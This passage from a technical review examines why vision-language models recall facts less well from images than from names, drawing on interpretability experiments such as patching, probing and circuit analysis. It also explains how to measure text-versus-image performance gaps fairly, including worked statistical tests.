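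They began with attribution patching, a way to estimate which parts of a network matter for an answer. For 100 correct answers from each model, they added random noise to the tokens of the name or the picture, which changed the model's predictions. They measured this damage as the KL divergence between the original and the noisy predictions. Then they scored each attention part and MLP:

importance ≈ |gradient of damage × (original output − noisy output)|

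The gradient measures how strongly the damage depends on that part's output, and the bracket measures how far the noise moved the output. A high score predicts that restoring the original output would undo much of the damage. In the text-only backbones, the high scores were in the early layers at the name and in the middle-to-late layers at the last token of the prompt. Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL had the same pattern when they received pictures. The LLaVA models lacked the high scores in the early layers.

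These scores are only estimates, so Venhoff and colleagues next used activation patching, which replaces the outputs and checks whether the answer changes. For each LLaVA model, they took 100 questions that the backbone answered correctly and the VLM got wrong. They saved the outputs of the backbone's early MLPs as it read the name, and inserted them into the VLM as it processed the picture. On average, this corrected 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions.

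The 35% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose each insertion point by calculating where it would push the VLM most strongly towards the backbone's answer, which was correct for all of these questions. They also report the range of layers that worked best. Because the backbone's MLPs may already have retrieved the fact, the inserted outputs could contain "Argentina" as well as the identity of the glacier. The experiment shows that the LLaVA models lack something useful in their early layers, but late recognition may not be the reason.

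A baseline in the same experiment, back-patching, tests more directly whether timing is the problem. It copies the VLM's own representation of the picture from later layers into earlier ones, which gives the early MLPs another chance to use it. This corrected only 13% of the answers. We would expect more if timing were the main problem, although the early layers may handle these representations badly because they don't normally receive them.

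Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the activations at each layer to predict which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. For the LLaVA models, the probe did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. For Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL, it did well at every layer. But the probe used the activations at the words of the question, so a poor early result could mean that the model had already identified the object and the information was still in the visual tokens. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses.

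### Late recognition or late transfer?

Cohen and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on a picture of one subject and, at a chosen layer, replaced its visual tokens with those from a picture of another. When they made the swap in the first half of the network, the model named the new subject. When they made it at about layer 20 of 32 or later, the model named the original subject, so the identity had already moved to other tokens by then.

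They then froze the visual tokens at an early layer, so that later layers could read them but not process them further. This prevented most recognition in LLaVA-1.5-7B. But a LLaVA-MORE model with a SigLIP encoder still recognised almost half of its subjects when the tokens were frozen from the start. For those subjects, the visual tokens already contained enough information, but the model was slow to pass it on.

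This lets us test the explanation within a single model. If late recognition causes the loss, subjects that a model can identify from early visual tokens should have a smaller recall gap. In LLaVA-MORE with a CLIP encoder, the gap was 18.2 points for these subjects and 15.4 for the others. With SigLIP, it was 18.3 and 17.0. The models also knew more about the subjects they identified early, so we should compare the losses as a share of the score when the subject is named. The models then lost slightly less on the early subjects, 41% compared with 44% with CLIP and 44% compared with 50% with SigLIP. By either measure, early identification made little difference. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity still doesn't reach the words of the question soon enough. That would fit the probing results, but it would mean the delay is in transferring the information, not in recognizing the subject.

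The match between timing and loss across Venhoff and colleagues' five models is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the three late models were picked at random from the five, they would be the three with large gaps one time in ten. The three LLaVA models share a design, so they hardly count as separate cases. Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL had far more image training, which could have improved their recall in ways unrelated to timing.

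The researchers also found that visual tokens in the LLaVA models point in directions almost unrelated to those of word vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.08 (1 would mean the same direction). They didn't measure this for Gemma or Qwen2.5-VL, so we don't know whether it separates the two groups. A better test would be to follow one VLM through training and check whether the recall gap closes as the identity starts to appear in earlier layers. Testing the two Pixtral models, whose gaps are 5 and 12 points, would also help.

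### Writing the name before answering

If the early layers can retrieve facts about a name, a VLM could answer better by writing the name down first. The words it has written then pass through all the layers from the start, like the words of a typed question. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by prompting the VLM to describe the image, identify the subject and summarise facts about it before answering.

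The gap almost disappeared for Pixtral-Large, and Pixtral-12B outscored its backbone. LLaVA-1.5-13B closed half of its gap. But LLaVA-MORE's gap stayed at 18 points, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's grew from 11 to 17, partly because it often gave badly structured responses. These results fit poorly with the "too late" explanation, because the models with some of the largest gaps had recognised these subjects and should have benefited the most. Some of their gap may be text loss, because the named scores come from the original backbones.

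### Which step fails in newer models?

Min and colleagues examined four models trained to reason at length, with between 9 and 30 billion parameters. On average, 76.3% of their errors on ViQuAE came from misidentifying the pictured subject. When the researchers supplied the correct name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly, which fixed about 65% of all errors. A model that reasons in writing will often name the subject before it recalls the fact, which may have removed much of the recall gap and left recognition as the main problem.

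Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, found nearly the opposite with four somewhat older models, including Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They sorted the models' answers to questions from PopVQA and to questions about plants and animals. The ranges show percentages of all questions across the four models.

| Outcome | PopVQA | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
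| Didn't recognise the thing | 9.2–22.7 | 6.4–26.4 |
| Recognised it, and answered correctly only when given the name | 14.4–21.0 | 13.0–21.3 |
| Recognised it, but was wrong even when given the name | 36.8–37.7 | 50.7–63.8 |

Part of the disagreement comes from how Vo and colleagues tested recognition. They asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this a Pale Tussock Moth?" and repeated them with three wrong names chosen at random from the same category. A model might pass by ruling out three very different insects, even if it couldn't produce the moth's name. A wrong answer to a factual question about the pictured moth would then count as a failure of recall. This can't explain the bottom row, because those answers stayed wrong when the question included the name. Harder questions and less capable models are more likely reasons there.

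Min and colleagues also tested what helps recognition, using questions that a model got right in some of its eight attempts, so it evidently had the knowledge to recognise the subject. They took a failed attempt, inserted a sentence just before the first wrong guess, and let the model continue. Inserting a distinctive detail, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised accuracy by 13.3 points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the image raised it by 2.1 points. The comparison is biased towards the details, because they kept only those from which another model could name the subject without seeing the image.

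They then trained two Qwen3.5 models to look for such details, using only questions that asked for a name. Recognition improved by about 2 points, and accuracy on factual questions rose by 2.0 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. The gains are small, but they support the claim that recognition was limiting accuracy on the factual questions.

### What makes a VLM better at recognition?

*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) tested 15 VLMs with 7 to 13 billion parameters on five-option questions about pictures that require fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog or kinds of flower. Molmo scored 68.4%, while its vision encoder, CLIP, scored 86.7%. Even Qwen2-VL, the best of the VLMs, scored 4.6 points below its encoder. Zhang et al. and Geigle et al. had both reported this kind of shortfall in 2024.

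CLIP answered by using its text encoder to check which option best matched the picture, so its image encoder's features contained enough information to choose the right option much more often than Molmo did. VLM developers keep only the image encoder, and Molmo lacked a good enough connection between those features and the names.

To find out what improves recognition, Ghosh and colleagues started with a weak LLaVA-style model and changed one thing at a time until they reached Qwen2-VL. The last column shows how much each change improved scores on general image questions, including MMMU.

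| Change | Recognition accuracy | Gain | Gain on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: CLIP encoder, Vicuna backbone, no caption training | 52.8 | | |
| Train the projector on captions | 57.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Replace Vicuna with Qwen2-7B | 63.0 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Replace CLIP with a stronger encoder, DFN-CLIP | 68.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Train the backbone on captions too | 73.4 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
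| Switch to Qwen2-VL's design and pretraining | 85.5 | 12.1 | 11.2 |
| Switch to Qwen2-VL's instruction data | 87.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Of the 35.1-point difference, the backbone accounts for 15%, the encoder for 14% and the two kinds of caption training for 30%. Another 34% came with the switch to Qwen2-VL's design and pretraining. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this mainly to the amount of data, since Qwen2-VL trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and their caption set had about 200 million. They didn't test that directly, and the architecture changed in the same step.

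Each change's share of the gain also depends on the order of the changes. Replacing CLIP with DFN-CLIP added 5.0 points here, but only 0.1 in a model with the Vicuna backbone and no caption training. Replacing Vicuna with Qwen2-7B added 8.6 points before caption training and 5.1 after it.

A better language model helps a VLM tell flowers apart, even though it doesn't change the image features. The weaker models also gave their answers in the correct form, so formatting doesn't explain the difference. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the better backbone contains more knowledge about the options. A model that has learned from text what a foxglove looks like has a better chance of picking it out, so recognition depends partly on stored knowledge.

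## How does image information reach the parts of the model that hold knowledge?

Image information can reach a VLM's answer by two routes. It can move directly from the visual tokens to the final token of the prompt, or it can pass through the question's tokens first. The route depends on the task and sometimes on how the question is posed. Visual tokens tend to resemble text more closely in later layers. Copying the later versions into earlier layers improves accuracy on simple tasks but barely helps with factual questions, so there is little evidence so far that poor alignment between visual tokens and text explains many errors on expert questions.

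### Measuring how closely visual tokens resemble text

Each layer of a language model computes a new vector for every token. The visual tokens from a photograph of a tick are well aligned with text if their vectors point in similar directions to the vectors for the word "tick". Parts of the model that retrieve facts about ticks when given the word would then probably respond to the photograph too. If the alignment is poor, the model may have both the visual details and the facts but fail to connect them.

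The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A picture has hundreds of visual tokens, and few of them correspond to exactly one word. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, therefore pair each picture with a text that has the same content, such as a list of the objects shown. At each layer, they find the most similar text token for every visual token and average the results:

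alignment at layer ℓ = average over i of maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)

Here vᵢ and tⱼ are the vectors of the visual and text tokens at that layer. Alignment rose gradually with depth in all three models tested, although in Gemma-3-12B it was high through most of the network.

Cosine similarity can mislead because the vectors in a layer often share a large common component. For instance, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but after we subtract the common part, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. For this reason, *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) subtracts an average vector before making any comparisons.

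The result also depends on what researchers compare the visual tokens with. A popular method, the logit lens, applies the matrix that the model uses to choose its next word to a visual token, and lists the highest-scoring words. That matrix suits the last layers, so the method can miss meaning in earlier ones. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compared visual tokens with words in full sentences, using the words' vectors from several layers. Across 15 VLMs, this made 68% of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a comparison with the model's input word vectors. A token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that at least one of the five closest words fitted the image.

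Visual tokens in the early layers most resembled words as represented in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 16. This makes sense because the vision encoder has already processed the image, while a word enters the model without any context. This mismatch may be why comparisons within a single layer find poor alignment early on. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) likewise finds partial alignment at the input, and attributes the common belief that alignment happens later to the logit lens. But even if visual tokens carry meaning from the start, the early layers may not be able to use it, since they normally receive words in a much less processed form.

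Wybitul, Rando and colleagues tested alignment in reverse. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its representation at that layer pointed the same way. GPT-5 then tried to say what the image showed. For images made using layer 1, it recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons. The seasons result is less impressive because the prompt gave the category, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Without such hints, GPT-5 reliably recognised only the animals. It could also fail because the search had not found a suitable image, even where alignment was good, so Wybitul and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on alignment. The results are weak evidence about the LLaVA models with large recall gaps, since even the larger Gemma-3-12B had no such gap when Venhoff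 and colleagues tested it.

### Separate circuits for the same task

Nikankin and colleagues studied whether a model uses the same internal parts to do a task from a picture as it does from text. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B five tasks in both forms: counting objects, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

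For each task and format, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and individual MLP neurons that accounts for most of the model's performance. They estimated each part's importance, kept the highest-scoring parts, and replaced the outputs of the rest with outputs from a prompt that had a different answer. The circuit was the smallest set that preserved more than 80% of the model's preference for the correct answer. On average, text circuits contained 7% of the model's parts and picture circuits 15%.

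They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared parts divided by the number in either circuit. Large circuits share some parts by chance, so they corrected for this:

corrected overlap = (overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

The average was only 18%. It was close to zero for the parts that process the picture or its text equivalent, 12% for those that process the question, and 38% for those that produce the answer.

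When Nikankin and colleagues exchanged the question-processing parts or the answer-producing parts between the picture and text circuits, performance hardly changed, which shows that different parts can do the same job. When they exchanged the parts that process the picture or its text equivalent, performance fell to the level obtained with randomly chosen parts. This suggests that the accuracy gap mainly arises while the model processes the picture, before it works out what the question requires.

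### Back-patching

If visual tokens become text-like only after other tokens have taken information from them, supplying their later vectors at an earlier layer should help. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by copying the visual tokens' vectors from a layer in the model's second half into one in its first half, then letting the model continue from there. This method, called back-patching, was the baseline in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment.

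Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. On VQAv2, a general test of questions about photographs, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points. Repeating the procedure within a run nearly always lowered accuracy, perhaps because the vectors became too different from anything the model had processed in training.

The gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers, kept the best pair for each model and task, and don't describe checking that choice on separate questions.

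Back-patching also sends the visual tokens through some layers twice, so the extra computation alone might explain the gains. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text prompts too. The gains were smaller than those for images in about 79% of cases, which supports the idea that alignment matters. But the models often had little room to improve on text. Qwen2-VL-7B already solved 99.2% of the typed arithmetic problems, so the control could add at most 0.8 percentage points there. It would be fairer to compare only tasks where the text and image scores started out similar.

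### When does the model use the image?

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue that small VLMs mostly process text at first and use the image only in the final layers. They studied PaliGemma-3B, PaliGemma2-10B and Qwen2-VL-2B, usually with 100 to 200 images and the question "How many objects are in the image?"

Shanbhag and colleagues copied the visual tokens' vectors from layers 2–4 of PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, into layers 15–17. This hardly affected the model's output. The average KL divergence from its normal predictions was 0.20, compared with 34.23 when they did the same with text tokens. The other two models they tested showed a similar contrast. The researchers conclude that visual tokens are already rich in meaning when they enter the language model and change little until late in the network.

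This result could also be explained by the model having already moved what it needs from the visual tokens to the text tokens by layer 15, in which case replacing the visual tokens would make little difference whatever they contained. When the researchers copied the early vectors into the middle layers instead, the divergence was 0.89, which is consistent with the model taking information from the visual tokens in those layers. Their other evidence for stability is a high cosine similarity between the visual tokens of neighbouring layers, but they didn't subtract the common component, and that component could make any two layers look alike.

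They also found that the final token gives each visual token much less attention than each text token. However, PaliGemma-3B has 1,024 visual tokens, so an average weight of 0.0005 would add up to about half of all its attention. (The peak value they report, 0.0013, would add up to 133%, so the weights or the number of tokens must be wrong.)

A better test is to insert visual tokens from a different picture and see whether the answer changes. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) did this with pairs of pictures that required different answers to the same question. When Qwen3-VL-4B was asked where one object was relative to another, swapping the visual tokens stopped affecting the answer after the middle layers, because the information had moved to the words of the question. When it was asked to name an object, the swap affected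 the answer throughout the network, because the object's identity passed directly from the visual tokens to the final token.

They also inserted the question's words from one run into another at every layer, so that the words carried information about one picture and the visual tokens about the other. The first column of results below shows how often the answer matched the information in the words. The second shows the same measure when they replaced the picture with random noise, so that only the words carried useful information. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in points, when they prevented certain tokens from reading the image. All results are for Qwen3-VL-4B on natural images.

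| Task | Answer followed the words | Accuracy from the words alone | Final token can't read the image | Question can't read the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 3.3% | 81.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relate two objects | 91.4% | 94.9% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Locate an object | 89.9% | 95.8% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

In the first row, the model almost always named the object in the visual tokens, yet it did just as well when the final token couldn't read them. According to Salazar and colleagues, the words also contain the object's identity, and the model uses them as a backup when the direct route is blocked. Blocking a route therefore shows what a model can do without it, which may differ from what the model normally does.

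The words alone were enough to answer 82% to 100% of the questions that the model had answered correctly with the real picture. This range covers all the tasks, including those with drawings of simple shapes.

The backup route is less dependable in older models. When the words of the question couldn't receive information from the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy at naming shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy did not fall on the same test.

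### Do these findings conflict?

The experiments are mostly compatible, but the claim that models don't use images until the final layers is too general. In Qwen3-VL-4B, information about spatial relations reached the question's words by the middle layers. The claim fits object naming better, since that information reaches the final token late. PaliGemma may also work differently from Qwen3-VL, and Shanbhag and colleagues didn't test which of these routes their counting question used.

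Back-patching seems to conflict more directly with *Process then Retrieve*. Nikankin and colleagues found that visual tokens benefit from more processing, while Shanbhag and colleagues found that the late layers work equally well with unprocessed ones. Both can be true if the model has extracted most of what it needs from the image before the late layers. More processing would then help the earlier layers that extract this information but make little difference to the late ones.

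Backup routes also make one of Shanbhag and colleagues' experiments hard to interpret. The researchers disabled the 20 attention heads that attended most to the image. The model's caption accuracy fell from 83% to 66%, but its question accuracy stayed at 68%. The remaining heads may have carried enough information for the questions, or the model may have answered many of them from its text prior.

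### Does visual training change how a model handles text?

A model might also fail in the opposite direction, by not applying what it learned from images to questions in text. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, tested this with short programs that draw the lines of rectangles and trapeziums in random order. The model has to count each kind of shape. Counting them is hard from the code, because the model must work out which lines belong together and estimate their angles, but much easier from the finished drawing.

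One study compared Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo with their vision-trained versions, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. The vision-trained models did far better when they saw the drawings. With only the code for the drawings, they did about as well as the text-only models, with or without worked examples and written reasoning. Probes of the vision-trained models' internal representations found no more information about the shapes than in the text-only models. Visual training had taught the models to use images but not to picture what a text describes.

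Singh and colleagues then tried to teach this through self-distillation, although not the kind that Sun and colleagues used to lengthen models' answers. They made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The frozen teacher saw a drawing, and the student saw only the code for it. Training pushed the student's internal state at the point where its answer would begin towards the teacher's:

loss = average over layers of ‖s/‖s‖ − t/‖t‖‖²

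Here s and t are the student's and teacher's vectors. Neither copy received a question or the correct counts, but the student became better at counting shapes from code. It also improved on drawings with up to eight shapes, after training on drawings with no more than four. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples.

The result shows that visual training had left room for improvement, but it doesn't prove that the student learned to visualise. Practice with drawing code could have helped in other ways. A student trained on the same code without the teacher's image representations would be a useful control.

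The training also lowered the VLM's MMLU score from 72.5% to 70.1%. This 2.4-point loss is larger than most of the losses the Qwen Team reports for Qwen3-VL on knowledge tests, though Singh and colleagues call the damage minimal. The training's benefits would not justify the loss in a model meant to answer expert questions in text.

Wu and colleagues trained their models on images and text from the start, and the models did get better at typed questions about spatial relations. Whether visual training helps with text may therefore depend on when it begins, but the two studies used very different tasks.

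### Feeding image features into several layers

DeepStack supplies image features to several layers of the backbone as well as to its input. The original version adds close-up crops of the image at the first four layers. Qwen3-VL uses a version of the same idea, adding extra encoder features at its first three layers. This design could help if a standard VLM receives too little visual information early on.

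Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which image features determine a model's answer. They changed a red object in a photograph to blue, then supplied features from the altered photograph either at the input only or at the later entry points only. Altering the input changed 65% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers about the object's colour and 74% of Qwen3-VL-32B's, while altering the later features changed none. In the original DeepStack model, altering the input changed 5% of answers and altering the later features changed 63%. Models with the same general design can therefore rely on different features after training.

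They also removed each set of features and asked about attributes of objects in GQA photographs:

| Model | All features | Input only | Later features only | No features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.5 | 72.2 | 54.5 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.8 | 71.9 | 67.6 | 43.2 |
| Original DeepStack, 7B | 79.5 | 77.9 | 76.1 | 11.5 |

The later features added less than a point to either Qwen model's accuracy, though they can matter more when the input is poor. In a test with blurred stripes, both models lost 50 points when all their features came from the blurred picture. Taking the later features from a sharp picture instead restored 48 of those points in the 32B model but only 8 in the 8B model. On low-resolution documents, sharp later features hardly helped either model.

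DeepStack may still be useful in Qwen3-VL. The Qwen Team reported better results on documents when it used DeepStack in pretraining, and removing features from a finished model is a different test from training without them. But Du and colleagues asked about visible attributes, and more visual detail doesn't necessarily help a model connect a picture with stored facts. In Vo and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B still often recognised a plant or animal but could answer a question about it only when given the name.

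Some other designs supply image features only at individual layers, not in the input. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) finds that such features stay separate from text representations at every depth, while visual tokens in the input gradually move closer to the text representations. DeepStack adds its extra features to tokens that go through the whole backbone, so this finding may not apply to it.

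### From simple tasks to expert questions

Counting shapes and naming colours require almost no specialist knowledge. The closest task to an expert question in these studies is Nikankin and colleagues' factual recall test, which asks about an athlete's sport, a landmark's country or a musician's instrument. Back-patching did little for it:

| Model | Accuracy when named | Accuracy when shown | Gain from back-patching | Share of gap closed |
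|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5 | 68.1 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.4 | 45.0 | 2.4 | 6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.7 | 66.5 | 1.8 | 13% |

By contrast, back-patching raised Pixtral's accuracy at judging the mood of a scene by 17.8 points, closing 62% of its gap. On factual recall, the control on text prompts did better than back-patching in more than half of the settings for Qwen2-VL and Gemma, so even the small gains may have come from extra computation.

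One likely reason is that the models didn't recognise many of the people and landmarks. Nikankin and colleagues found a 14-point gap for Gemma-3-12B, but they didn't restrict the test to subjects the models could name. Venhoff and colleagues applied that restriction and found no gap for the same model. Nikankin and colleagues also used only names that split into a fixed number of tokens, so their named and pictured questions covered partly different subjects. The gaps in the table therefore mix recognition, recall and differences in difficulty. But back-patching also corrected few answers in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, even though the models had recognised those subjects.

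Image information could also take a different route on an exam. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, Qwen3-VL-4B began to pass an object's identity through the words of the question instead of reading it only from the visual tokens. Many medical exams list the options too, and their questions often include a long patient history. Removing the options might change how the model uses a scan, as well as making the answer harder to guess.

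These studies also mostly examine the model as it produces a short answer. If a model first describes a scan in writing, its later steps should depend less on how well the visual tokens align with text and more on whether the description is correct.

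## How can the gap be measured fairly?

To measure the gap fairly, a tester gives the same questions, under the same conditions, either to two models that differ only in image training or to one model in two formats. The tester then compares the answers question by question, which detects much smaller differences than comparing averages. Even so, a popular test like GPQA has too few questions to detect a loss of 2 points reliably. Many natively multimodal models also have no text-only counterpart, so there is no direct way to measure how much image training reduced their performance on text.

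### Choosing the measure and the models

A law firm choosing between a text-only model and a VLM for typed documents needs to know the text loss. A hospital that plans to submit scanned letters needs to know the format gap, and one that plans to submit photographs of rashes needs to know the recall gap.

Measuring text loss requires a multimodal model and a text-only model that match in backbone, size and release. An older baseline can make a small loss look like a large gain, as it did for Qwen3-VL-30B. Testing both models afresh is also safer than copying published scores. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* and the Qwen3-Omni report give identical scores for the text-only 30B models on at least 12 results. These models normally choose their words partly at random, so two separate rounds of testing would almost never produce so many identical scores. The Qwen Team probably tested the text-only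 models once and reused the scores, which is fair only if it tested the later models in exactly the same way.

### Keeping the conditions equal

The typed and screenshot prompts should match, including the order of their sentences. In Sun and colleagues' printed MMLU example, the instruction about the answer's format comes after the options in the typed version but between the question and the options in the screenshot. Typing the whole prompt first and then turning that exact text into an image avoids such differences.

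The limit on answer length should be the same in both formats, and high enough that the model rarely reaches it. Sun and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens in most conditions. On typed GSM8K problems, Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers averaged 521 words and its right answers 94, so some of the wrong ones probably ran into the limit. This model writes much longer answers to typed problems than to screenshots, so a tight limit would lower the typed score more and hide part of the gap. The Qwen Team set a much higher limit of 32,768 tokens for its VLMs on most text tests.

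Answers can differ in length even under the same limit. The tester shouldn't equalize them in the main comparison, because if a picture makes the model reason less, that is part of the gap. A second run that asks for step-by-step reasoning in both formats can show how much of the gap remains.

The rule for extracting answers can also favour one format. With their standard prompt, Hua and colleagues take the first and last option letters in a response and mark it correct if either is right. A response in which these letters differ gets two chances, which helps whichever format produces longer responses. It is better to accept only one final answer and to report how often the model gave none in each format.

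### Splitting the total into its parts

Suppose we have 2,000 typed pharmacology questions and get these (invented) results:

| Model and input | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model, typed question | 1,640 | 82.0% |
| VLM, typed question | 1,580 | 79.0% |
| VLM, typed question with a blank image | 1,576 | 78.8% |
| VLM, its own transcript of the screenshot | 1,540 | 77.0% |
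| VLM, screenshot | 1,480 | 74.0% |

The VLM with screenshots trails the text-only model by 8 points. This total has two parts:

text-only, typed − VLM, screenshot = text loss + format gap = (82 − 79) + (79 − 74) = 3 + 5

The other two rows are controls. Adding a blank image lowers the score by only 0.2 points, so the presence of an image explains almost none of the format gap, as in the control that Hua and colleagues ran. Replacing the original text with the transcript lowers the score by 2 points, so misreading accounts for about 2 of the 5 points. The other 3 must come from something else, such as shorter reasoning.

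This last step assumes that the model makes the same reading mistakes when it transcribes as when it answers. The tester should check the transcripts against the originals, because models sometimes don't transcribe the text as instructed. When Sun and colleagues asked for 300 transcripts of text in a handwriting font, 15 of the outputs followed the answer instruction printed in the image instead. Large, plain type also reduces reading errors, since font and size can change the gap.

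Now suppose the exam has another 500 questions with tables shown as images, and the VLM gets 66% of them right. The 13-point difference from its 79% on typed questions is a question-set gap, and it may only mean that the second set is harder. To find out, we type out the tables and ask the 500 questions again. If the VLM now scores 72%, then

79 − 66 = (79 − 72) + (72 − 66) = 7 + 6

The first 7 points reflect the difficulty of the questions, and only the other 6 are a format gap. Text can't fully describe an X-ray, but human scores on both sets of questions can give a rough idea of how hard each set is, as the surgeons' scores did for ChatGPT-4.

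### What counts as the same content?

A screenshot can repeat a typed question word for word, but somebody has to write the text version of a photograph. If the text version of a photograph of a rash names the disease, the question becomes easier, because the model no longer has to recognise the rash. That is acceptable for measuring the recall gap, where the tester checks recognition separately, but not for a comparison meant to keep the information equal.

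A text description of a picture can give away the answer without naming it. "A bull's-eye rash", for example, is so closely associated with Lyme disease that it almost names the disease. Describing only the ring's size and colours is safer. A description can also make the text version too hard by omitting a detail that an expert would notice in the picture. One safeguard is to have someone who doesn't know the answer write the description. Two similar groups of experts can then answer the question, one from the description and the other from the picture. If the groups do equally well, the two versions are about equally informative, at least to people.

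Researchers disagree about how closely the text and image versions of a question must match. Sun and colleagues use screenshots that keep the wording identical but test little beyond reading. SEAM allows more difference, for example by pairing a SMILES string with a drawing of the same molecule. Hua and colleagues argue that a word and a picture can never be perfectly equivalent, because a word is general and a picture shows one particular example. They settle for "semantic recoverability", meaning a model must be able to turn the pictures back into words and still answer correctly.

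This check can reveal missing information but not extra information. The prompt is for a short word or phrase to replace each picture, so a picture of "a patient" could pass even if it also showed the patient's age and sex. The choice of picture also affects accuracy. On 376 questions for which Hua and colleagues had two sets of pictures, accuracy was 4.6% higher with newly generated pictures than with pictures from an existing collection, many of which contained distracting details.

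Eight models have scores on both SEAM and the test by Hua and colleagues. Models that score well on one tend to score well on the other, with a correlation of 0.81 for text and 0.91 for images, but the correlation between the gaps on the two tests is −0.03. Hua and colleagues conclude that the tests capture different aspects of the gap. They may be right, but with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between gaps runs from about −0.7 to 0.7. The two gaps could still be closely related.

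### McNemar's test

The 3-point text loss in the pharmacology example could be luck. To find out, we sort the 2,000 typed questions by which model answered them correctly:

| | VLM right | VLM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model right | 1,510 | 130 |
| Text-only model wrong | 70 | 290 |

On 1,800 questions, both models were right or both were wrong, which tells us nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 200. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss, and we would expect each model to win about 100. Writing b and c for the two counts, the test calculates

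(b − c)² / (b + c) = (130 − 70)² / (130 + 70) = 18

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A result of 18 or more would occur by chance about once in 45,000 tests. When the models disagree on only a few questions, calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is better, as Sun and colleagues did.

If we had only the two averages, the margin of error on the 3-point loss would be about 2.5 points. Pairing the answers reduces it to 1.4. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" improvement, because models tend to miss the same questions. In 40 comparisons between models from a public leaderboard, pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 (Kotawala, 2026, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*). Readers can't pair the answers if a developer publishes only averages, which is a good reason to publish the result for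 each question.

### How many questions are enough?

The number of questions needed depends on the size of the difference, δ, and on the share of questions, p, that a model gets right in one condition but not in the other:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p / δ²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. To detect a 2-point difference when 10% of answers differ, we need

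N = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,960 questions

Detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many. We can also turn the formula round to find the smallest difference that a test of a given size would detect reliably:

δ = 2.80 × √(p / N)

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) works through a comparison of two methods on 200 questions. One method alone was right on 18 questions, and the other alone was right on 17. This near-tie is weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because the comparison could not reliably detect a difference smaller than 8.3 points.

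Here are the corresponding figures, in percentage points, for tests commonly used to measure text knowledge:

| Test | Questions | If 10% of answers differ | If 20% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| MMLU (test questions) | 14,042 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| GPQA Extended | 546 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| GPQA Main | 448 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 6.3 | 8.9 |

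GPQA appears three times because it has three nested subsets. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists their sizes. Diamond keeps only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Sun and colleagues used Main, while Choi and colleagues used Diamond, so any gap between their scores would partly reflect the difficulty of the questions.

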